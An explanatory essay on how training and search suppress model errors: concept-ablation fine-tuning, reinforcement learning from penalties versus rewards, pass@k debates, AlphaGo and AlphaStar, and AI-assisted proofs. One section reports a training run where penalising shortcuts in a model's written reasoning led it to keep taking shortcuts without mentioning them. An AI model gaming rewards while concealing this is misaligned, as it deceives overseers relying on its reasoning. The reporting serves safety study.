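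This improved truthfulness by 9.8% more than the best ordinary steering method and shortened reasoning by 12.2% more, for the same performance on unrelated tasks. The truthfulness edits mainly changed a few heads, while the edits for shorter reasoning changed many units across the network, which may explain why steering at a single layer did almost nothing to shorten reasoning. Shorter reasoning at similar accuracy saves time but doesn't improve the model's decisions.

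Removing a direction during training can have a more fundamental effect, because it changes what the model learns. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that projects out unwanted concepts while a model trains on new examples. The model has to learn the task without those concepts, and after training it runs with nothing removed.

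In one test, the model chose a pronoun to complete a sentence. Every training example fitted both the grammatical rule and a stereotype about which gender does which job. Ordinary training taught the model the stereotype, so it failed when the researchers reversed the stereotype. On this and similar tasks, projecting out the misleading concepts in some cases raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. Filtering could not have fixed these training sets, because every example contained the misleading pattern.

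In another test, models learned to write insecure code, which normally also leads them to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Projecting out directions linked to subjects such as crime and violence made these harmful answers 18 times rarer in one model and 6 times rarer in another. Both models could still write insecure code.

The researchers decided which directions to remove by reading examples of what each one responded to and judging which were unwanted. Removing those directions reduced harmful answers more than removing random ones did. The method failed on a task with two closely related grammatical concepts, which the researchers couldn't separate. It also blocks only the concepts they identify, so a model may learn a different shortcut or represent a removed concept in another way.

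Kei, a commenter on the work, pointed out that the persona-vector researchers got similar results by doing the opposite, adding the unwanted direction during training. If the vector already supplies the trait, training does less to build it into the weights, and the trait goes away when the researchers remove the vector.

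## Training by penalising mistakes, and whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Steering vectors and contrastive decoding suppress mistakes while a model runs. Developers can also suppress them permanently by letting the model attempt problems and adjusting its weights when it fails. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so the training needs no human raters. The usual method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, scores each attempt +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Researchers have separated the reward from the penalty to see what each contributes.

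### Counting attempts

These studies rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 tries all fail is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can solve it at all.

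Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 60% of the time and a hard problem 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 30.5% and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the success rate on the easy problem to 95% but lowers it on the hard problem to 0.1%, average pass@1 rises to about 48% and average pass@256 falls to about 61%. The trained model is then better for a user who sees only one answer, while the base model is better for someone who can check 256.

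### Learning only from wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one version of a model only on its wrong answers, making them less likely, and another only on its right answers. Training used 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each problem per round. The tests were separate MATH problems and two competitions, AMC23 (40 problems) and AIME 2025 (30 problems). The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with pass@1 before each slash and pass@256 after it.

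| Training | MATH | AMC23 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% / 96.9% | 41.0% / 100% | 6.1% / 46.7% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% / 96.9% | 60.9% / 100% | 10.0% / 53.3% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% / 91.2% | 62.6% / 92.5% | 11.6% / 43.3% |
| Both, standard method (GRPO) | 76.3% / 95.5% | 61.7% / 97.5% | 10.3% / 50.0% |
| Both, rewards at a tenth of their strength | 76.6% / 96.7% | 62.0% / 97.5% | 10.6% / 56.7% |

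With one attempt, training on penalties alone did almost as well as the standard method, even though the model never received credit for a right answer. Its lead over the base model on MATH shrinks from 12.5 points with one attempt to 0.8 points with 16 and nothing with 256. With 256 attempts, it also ties with the base model on AMC23 and leads by only two problems out of 30 on AIME, although Zhu and colleagues describe the improvement as covering the whole range up to 256 attempts. We would expect the lead to shrink like this if penalties made solutions the model could already find more likely without losing the rare ones, some of which were lost when training on rewards alone.

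A second model, Qwen3-4B, gives cleaner evidence of hidden ability. When it writes out long reasoning before answering, it solves 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this reasoning mode off. Training with penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, while training with rewards alone brought no improvement. The model certainly had the ability before this training, and suppressing wrong answers was enough to bring it out.

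The answer key supplies up to one bit of information per attempt, or up to 60,000 bits for each round of 7,500 problems. Choosing three attention heads takes only 26 bits, so counting bits can't show that the ability to solve new problems was already in the model. The pass@k results are better evidence on whether it was.

### Where the removed probability goes

Before a model assigns probabilities, it computes a score for each possible next fragment of text. Zhu and colleagues work out how one penalty changes these scores. If the penalised fragment has probability *p* and some other fragment has probability *q*, the changes are proportional to

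- −*p* × (1 − *p*) for the penalised fragment
- +*p* × *q* for the other fragment

In the multiplication example, the right answer, 9,716, had a probability of 0.4, and the two mistakes, 9,616 and 9,706, had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose the model answers 9,616 and is penalised. With a step size of 1, the probability of 9,616 falls to 0.28, while that of 9,716 rises to 0.45 and that of 9,706 to 0.27. Most of the removed probability goes to whichever alternative was already most likely.

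Penalising a mistake helps when the right answer is the most likely alternative. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and two mistakes have 0.5 and 0.4, penalising the first mistake raises the second to 0.50 and the right answer only to 0.11. Training will then penalise the second mistake too, but the right answer gains little until training has made the more likely mistakes rarer. If the right answer starts at one in a million, its probability barely changes.

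The factor 1 − *p* also means that a penalty hardly affects a fragment the model is nearly certain of. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because wrong solutions contain plenty of correct grammar and notation that training should leave alone. But the penalty also hardly affects mistakes the model makes with near certainty, which might include widely shared errors.

Li and Liu's formula implied that rewards and penalties are interchangeable, but it describes ideal training that takes every possible answer into account. Eight attempts per problem produce only some of the right solutions. Rewarding one of them takes probability away from every other answer, including right solutions that did not come up. The rewarded solution then appears more often and is rewarded more often, until it displaces the others. Penalising a wrong answer moves its probability to the other answers, including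 the right solutions that did not come up.

With penalties alone, the model's performance declined noticeably after several hundred training steps. Keeping the rewards at a tenth of their normal strength prevented this.

### When penalties are not enough

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with two models on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of artificial logic puzzles. They trained each model for 300 steps and measured its accuracy on single attempts.

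| Model and task | Base model | Penalties only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

Penalties alone achieved nothing on the puzzles. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties work only where a model is already competent, which they measure by pass@k. Their categories fit the results imperfectly, because they class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet penalties helped it there slightly more than rewards did. The models' success rates before training fit the results better, since both models already solved at least about a third of the mathematics problems but fewer than one in fifty puzzles.

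The difference arises because removing one mistake barely helps when many others remain. Suppose the right answer to a puzzle has a 1% chance and the remaining 99% is spread evenly over 99 mistakes. Deleting one mistake raises the right answer to 1.01%, and deleting 50 raises it only to 2%. Rewarding a single success raises the right answer directly. Both models learned the puzzles much better from rewards and penalties together than from rewards alone, so failures are still useful once there are successes to build on.

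Wu and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with results from Qwen models. When they rewarded answers at random, Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score still rose from 40.8% to 57.5%, a gain more than half as large as the one from correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so this part of the gain must come from behaviour the model already had. Llama's score fell from 32.5% to 26.8% with random rewards.

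Qwen may also have been trained on some of the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it completed the rest word for word for 21% of the mathematics problems, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect, because random rewards also improved Qwen's score on a set of invented operations that it showed no sign of having memorised. Either way, Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so the success of penalties alone may be partly due to their choice of model family.

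### Which wrong answers teach most

A model soon stops making obvious mistakes, after which penalising them does little to improve it. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, therefore trained a separate model to write solutions that look sound but reach the wrong answer. They paired these with correct solutions from the model they wanted to improve, and trained that model to prefer the correct one in each pair.

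The three models tested had already been through reinforcement learning. Penalising convincing mistakes raised their average scores on seven benchmarks by 0.24 to 0.55 points. Penalising ordinary mistakes, sampled in the usual way, lowered all three averages, one by almost 4 points. The gains are consistent but small, and well short of the 2.03% given in the paper's summary. The method also trains on right answers, so these results can't isolate the effect of the penalties.

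According to an automatic classification, ordinary mistakes were mostly errors of logic, while convincing ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within coherent reasoning. Recognising such a mistake requires knowing that the fact or theorem is false. If the model doesn't know this, it can't tell from a penalty on the whole solution which line was wrong.

A wrong final answer can also follow many good steps. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate 19,000 solutions from DeepSeek's R1, a much stronger reasoning model. All of the solutions had wrong final answers. The trained model scored 41.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for the standard instruction-following version of the same model and 52.8% after training on the same number of correct solutions. This was an additive change, since the solutions came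 from a stronger model. But the result means that penalising every line of a failed solution also suppresses much sound work, such as checking a result and trying another approach. Yang and colleagues propose having two other models judge each step, so that training can reduce or reverse the penalty on the good ones.

### When a penalty only hides the mistake

A penalty can act only on what the grader detects. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

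A model can learn to stop writing "I will take the shortcut" while still taking it. Anyone who judged this run by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated how well the penalty worked. Shortcuts the model doesn't mention are also harder to find and correct later. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same thing could happen to any flaw that developers identify by its outward signs. If they penalise a biased model for the words it uses to express its bias, it may keep making biased decisions and justify them differently. To find out whether they have suppressed the bias, developers need to measure the decisions themselves, using a test they did not use in training.

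### The case that training only concentrates ability

The results with penalties alone suggest that reinforcement learning mostly reveals what a model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argue that this is true of reinforcement learning in general. Their trained models solved more problems than the base models on the first attempt but fewer when both got many attempts, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training continued. They also found that the base models could already produce the kind of reasoning in the trained models' solutions. Six versions of the training method gave similar results. Distillation, however, could add reasoning that the base model lacked.

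If training only concentrates probability on good solutions, a better way of sampling might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*, tried this without training or an answer key. They sample solutions in proportion to *p*^α, where *p* is the probability the base model gives the entire solution and α is greater than 1. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, calls this *sharpening* because it widens the gap between likely and unlikely solutions.

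Sharpening whole solutions takes into account what could come next, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens one fragment at a time. Suppose a solution can start with opening A, which has a probability of 0.6, or opening B, which has a probability of 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely endings, so each complete solution that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. B always leads to the same ending. With α = 4, sampling at the equivalent low temperature produces A 84% of the time, because it compares only 0.6 with 0.4. Sharpening whole solutions compares 0.06 with 0.4, so it produces B more than 99% of the time.

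Calculating these probabilities for every possible solution would take far too long, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of a solution and tends to keep the versions to which the base model gives a higher probability. They report that one answer chosen this way is about as accurate as one from a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate.

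That would be strong evidence that the ability was already there, but the method does not work everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 2025 competition, the method scored 13.8%, up from 9.6% for ordinary sampling but about the same as the 13.3% from always taking the most likely fragment. On 90 problems from earlier years, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below the 11.1% from taking the most likely fragments. It also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%, partly because more of them got stuck in repetition. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a method that favours probable text can produce it.

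Sharpening favours whichever solution the model assigns a higher probability, even if it is wrong, because it doesn't check solutions against correct answers. Reinforcement learning can correct such cases if the model produces the right solution often enough for it to be rewarded.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after training. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average pass@1 of 23.5%. Training clearly made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. However, the base model could solve these problems easily with repeated sampling, so the result is only weak evidence about harder ones.

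In a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues found that short training mostly improved formatting. The share of responses that put the answer in the required format rose from 9% to 53%. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when only correctly formatted answers counted, but changed much less when format was ignored. Adding vectors to the base model for the patterns that training had strengthened had nearly the same effect. But after another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

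### Problems that become solvable

Other researchers report larger gains from longer or better-planned training. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), *ProRL* (2025) found that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. Cai and colleagues add that ordinary training tends to stall because the standard method compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

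If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. Ordinary training therefore makes the least use of problems at the edge of the model's ability. At a success rate of 50%, 99% of groups are mixed, which is one reason self-play against an equally strong opponent is such productive practice in games.

Cai and colleagues therefore used 256 attempts per problem to find that edge. They trained the model on a few worked solutions that a teacher model had written for problems near the edge, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Each of their five models was trained on 60 to 103 of these solutions over three rounds. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models failed to solve 538 test problems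 in 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of them.

Some of the 226 could be luck. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and might well solve it in a second batch. But luck would also move problems from solved to unsolved, and the totals imply that only 38 moved that way, so the overall gain is much too large to be chance.

The gain may not all come from better reasoning. One of the five models, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, solved only 15% of MATH500 at the first attempt, whereas the distilled models that Venhoff and colleagues tested scored 94% or more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 9%, compared with 32.5% in tests by Wu and colleagues. The test conditions, perhaps a length limit or a strict answer format, seem to have lowered some models' scores, and training may have taught the models to cope with those conditions.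 Training on the teacher's solutions also adds to a model rather than only removing its flaws. Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on those solutions alone, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Ordinary training had uneven effects in the same experiments. It cut Llama's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But it tripled Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025, from 12.2% to 36.7%, which was more than the curriculum achieved. So the claim that base models always catch up is too strong, at least at 256 attempts.

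### More attempts or more steps?

A model that can use tools may fail because each attempt allows too few steps, no matter how many attempts it gets. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to search for the director's name and then search again using that name. If each attempt allowed only one search, even a thousand attempts could succeed only by guessing. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures success against both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

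They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and tested it on 100 others that needed two linked searches. With one attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 33.5%. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the trained model solved 81 questions and the base model 77. The gap grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. A third version, trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions, solved only 73. It also varied its searches less, averaging 15 different sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the one trained by reinforcement learning.

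Zhai and colleagues conclude that training taught the agent new capabilities, but the evidence is thin. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and six flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three. The base model might also be able to solve a question it missed on all 64 attempts, since 64 misses are compatible with a success rate of up to about 5%.

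Neither model benefited much from more than two searches, so training did not teach the agent to search further. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift towards strategies that the base model already used. They say most of the change was in how the agent reasoned about what it found. Yue and colleagues give a similar explanation, but the two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning adds ability.

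### What counts as new

Much of this disagreement comes from how many attempts the model is allowed at each problem. A language model gives almost every string of text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually solve everything, and no training could count as adding an ability. With only one attempt, every improvement would count as a new ability. Researchers have to choose a number in between, and their choice affects the conclusion. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 50%, the gain looks like better reliability at 256 attempts and like a new ability at ten.

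Models are also more likely to guess the right answer when they get many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one for about 23% of problems. Some of the base models' success at large *k* must come from guessing, which makes them look more capable than they are and training look less useful. Counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct would help. Cai and colleagues mention studies that look at the reasoning as well as the answer, and these are more favourable to reinforcement learning.

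Like the ablation studies, these studies compare a model only with an earlier version of itself, not with the people it learned from. After training on penalties, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved one AIME problem in ten at its first attempt, far fewer than the strong students who write up solutions to such problems solve. The models are also small, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and most training runs were short.

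Concentrating existing ability can still greatly improve a model's results on problems with many steps. In the earlier example of a solution with twenty independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 40% to 90% would raise the chance of finding the whole solution from about one in 90 million to about one in eight, even though every correct step was already among the model's most likely choices.

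## Systems that began with human data and passed the best humans

Unlike the small language models trained with penalties and rewards, some AI systems have played the strongest people or solved problems that people had failed to solve. For the game-playing systems, the developers also published enough to distinguish what the systems learned by imitation from what the developers added later.

### AlphaGo with and without search

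DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go from 160,000 games by strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go Server. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network to predict these players' moves, and it predicted 57% of them correctly. A copy of the network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more likely when it won and less likely when it lost. After a day of this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 rating points.

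Neither network looked ahead. AlphaGo does so with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations through many simulations. At each position in a simulation, the program tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gives it, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The program then evaluates the position it reaches and updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

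Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B only 0.1, but the simulations give A an average result of 0.4 and B an average of 0.6. With c = 1, the program has still tried A more often after 10 simulations. After 100, it has tried B about 69 times and A about 31 times, so it plays B. The simulations supplied the information needed to select B, so nobody had to label A as a mistake.

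AlphaGo evaluates positions in two ways. A simple, fast program plays the game out to the end, and a *value network* predicts the winner directly. The table shows the ratings of different versions of AlphaGo.

| Version of AlphaGo | Source of what it learned | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | Human games | 1517 |
| Search with fast playouts | Human games | 2416 |
| Search with playouts and value network | Human games and self-play | 2890 |
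| The same, on many machines | Human games and self-play | 3140 |

The network alone seems to have been weaker than the players it learned from. Crazy Stone, a Go program that had reached 6 dan on KGS, had a rating of 1929 in the same tournament. Search added about 900 points, even though every learned part of that version came from human games. The value network added another 474. In October 2015, the version that ran on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui, who was rated 2908, by 5–0, though Fan Hui won two of five faster informal games.

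The value network needed self-play because there were too few human games. When Silver and colleagues trained it on the KGS games, it memorised them, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. More human games might also have prevented the memorisation, but more accurate human players would not have.

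The imitation network remained useful inside the search. Replacing it with a much simpler move predictor cut the single-machine program's rating from 2890 to 2077. The search also worked better with the imitation network than with the stronger self-play copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play favours the single best one. Reinforcement learning can lower a language model's pass@k through a similar loss of variety.

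### The same network without human games

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and was given only the rules of Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had it play 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. The network learned to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better moves for it to learn from.

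For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on the KGS games and used it in a similar player. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. According to the paper's table of results, the self-taught network also had a lower error in predicting who won professional games (0.177 against 0.207), though the paper's text states the opposite.

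The experiment does not show that errors in the human games caused the gap. The self-taught network trained on about 30 times as many games. It also learned from how the search weighted all the legal moves, while a human record shows only the move played. A network trained on five million human games, with a strong player's assessment of every alternative, might have come much closer.

A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5185. Without search, always playing the move it rated most likely, its network reached 3055, which was higher than Fan Hui's rating and about 1,500 points above the original imitation network. Part of that gain came from a better network design, which added about 1,200 points when the researchers tested it with search. The rest came from training the network to imitate a search, which gave it some of the search's strength.

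AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later chose previously unknown variations more often. Go players had studied and shared such sequences for centuries, so this is good evidence that it played beyond what all human players had found together. Removing flaws can't explain this, because AlphaGo Zero never imitated people and so had no human errors to remove.

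AlphaGo Master is more relevant to whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online.

Counting bits of information is a poor way to measure what these programs gained. The rules of Go fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero received very little information about Go from outside. Its developers mostly added calculation, on a scale no human player could match.

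### AlphaStar and its human replays

In StarCraft II, players build up an economy and an army in real time while seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 replays by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They then trained it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. Training on these stronger games raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%.

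The three resulting agents, one for each of the game's races, had an average rating of 3,699 against people. This put them above 84% of players, but near the bottom of the range of ratings AlphaStar had learned from and about 2,500 points below the players in the filtered games. Under the game's rating model, a player 2,500 points behind wins fewer than one game in 100,000. The researchers had removed nearly all the weaker play from the final stage of training, but the agents still could not match the play that remained. A likely reason is that errors compound over the thousands of actions in a game.

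The agents then spent 44 days in a league, playing against current and past versions of one another. Some agents looked for weaknesses in the main agents, which then had to learn to defend themselves. The final ratings were 5,835, 6,048 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players. League training added about 2,350 points.

AlphaStar did not pass the best humans under these conditions. Two of the three agents still had ratings below 6,200, so every winner in the filtered games outranked them. Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the AlphaStar team, had a rating of about 6,335. An earlier version of AlphaStar had won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional, but it could see more of the map at once and had fewer limits on its actions, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race.

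Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the human data mattered, using shorter training on one map with one race. The ratings from these tests are on a different scale, where a bot that never acts scores zero.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1400 |
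| The same, with human strategies as goals | 1540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the game's Very Easy bot, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points. The researchers then penalised the agent for departing from its human-trained version, which encouraged it to keep human habits, and its score rose by another 380 points.

Vinyals and colleagues explain this by saying that new strategies are hard to discover. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft. Random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well, so the agent would normally stop trying them. Human replays contain many working strategies, and the penalty keeps the agent from forgetting them while it learns.

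Go is easier than StarCraft to learn without human data because even random moves eventually produce a winner, and the program can simulate the rest of the game exactly. The StarCraft test used limited training, so an agent without human data might have improved with much more.

### Search added to networks that imitate people

Search can also strengthen an imitator without new training. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a search of 50 simulations per move to the Maia chess networks and to a Go network trained on professional games. The networks had learned both to suggest moves and to judge positions from human games, so the search added only the rules of the game and calculation.

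With suitable settings, the version with search won more than 85% of games against the same network without search, a lead of about 300 rating points. The network without search was sampling its moves, so a low temperature might have removed some of the blunders that search removed.

Search also made the networks better at predicting people's moves. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for 1100-rated chess players and from 53.2% to 54.3% for 1900-rated players. The larger gain for the higher-rated players fits the idea that strong players calculate more.

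Jacob and colleagues conclude from Lichess ratings that the highest-level Maia network plays below the players it imitates, except in very fast games. In the later test of Allie, that network rated 2138 against 2500-rated opponents, well above those players. This conflict weakens the case that averaging away mistakes lifts a network above players rated as high as 1900.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players choose their moves at the same time, so planning well requires predicting what the others will do. Jacob and colleagues studied a version without negotiation. Their program used a search that maximised its expected score minus λ times a measure of how far its choices differed from those of a model that imitated human players. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted people's moves as well as the imitator did but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator.

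A version with a much weaker tie to human play (λ = 0.001) did best in a mixed group of eight programs, averaging 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for another search program with no such tie and 7.9% for the imitator. The gap between the two search programs could be due to chance, but staying near human play clearly did not lower the score much.

None of these programs played against people. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* does describe a version that combines its human-trained network with search as "possibly mildly-superhuman" while keeping some human style. But KataGo's ordinary search is already superhuman, so the human-trained network probably accounts for little of that strength.

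In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) used search to find what the human-trained network Maia-3 is missing. The program takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves in a position, has Stockfish evaluate them, and learns how to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated 2500 to 2800, it made almost no difference. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's top move failed for tactical reasons and the human had avoided it.

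In Go, search improved predictions of professionals' moves but not amateurs'. The benefit was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and 2025, which suggests it reflects the players' own calculation rather than moves they had memorised from computer analysis.

Even for players above 3000, Maia-3's top 16 moves included the one they chose in 99.7% of positions. The network seldom left the right move off this list, but it often didn't rank it first. But a typical chess position has only about 35 legal moves, so a list of 16 is not very selective. Carlson also measured prediction, not playing strength.

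### The mathematical results of 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs the next day.

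*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes checks of whether the formal statement matches the usual one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's core. The checks establish that the proof is correct but do not explain why it works. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

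Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, reading and extending each other's work, without finding a proof. That is close to the experiment of bringing all of a model's sources together. The AI-assisted proof is therefore strong evidence that people and AI together can go beyond the human record, but less clear evidence about what Claude could do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

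OpenAI's results from the previous month involved less guidance, so they are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert. Williams reports that the company released 706 significant results at once. According to Torres, Quanta Magazine gave the number as 377, most of them from a single prompt, and contrasted this with Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude.

A checker can also verify the individual steps of a proof. Take again a solution with twenty steps, each of which the model gets right 40% of the time. If the model can check only complete solutions, it needs about 90 million attempts on average. If it can check each step and retry the failures, it needs about 2.5 attempts per step, or 50 in all, even though it is no better at proposing steps. Real proofs are harder, because a checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

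We can't tell from these results how much suppressing errors contributed. A long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so reliability must have mattered. But training can combine imitation of human text with rewards and penalties, and the finished model can use tools, long computation and expert advice. AlphaGo's developers tested the network with and without search, but there appears to be no similar public comparison for either mathematical system, such as testing the same model on the problems after imitation alone.

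### Does human data set a ceiling?

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which systems would learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver and colleagues had already argued in the AlphaGo Zero paper that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems trained to copy it, while systems that learn from experience can in principle exceed human abilities.

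The records of these programs support the first half of that claim, though imitation alone left them below the experts' level. AlphaGo's imitation network appears to have been weaker than the amateurs it copied, and AlphaStar's imitators were far weaker than the players in its filtered replays. Both programs improved greatly once they could test their choices against the rules of the game.

The usual reply is that these systems started from human data. AlphaStar barely learned to play without it in the shorter tests, and AlphaGo's search depended on a network that had learned which moves people consider. The mathematical models depend even more on human work. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to Torres's summary of comments that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio made to Quanta Magazine. People also chose the question. A program that began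 with only the rules of logic could produce theorems indefinitely without reaching one that anybody wanted.

A limit on imitation need not limit a system that only starts with it, so both sides can be right. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still beat the best professionals. Those games might have held it back, since AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, later beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed features and playouts, which Zero didn't, so we can't tell from the match how much the human games held Master back.

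How far this approach extends depends on whether its results can be tested. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

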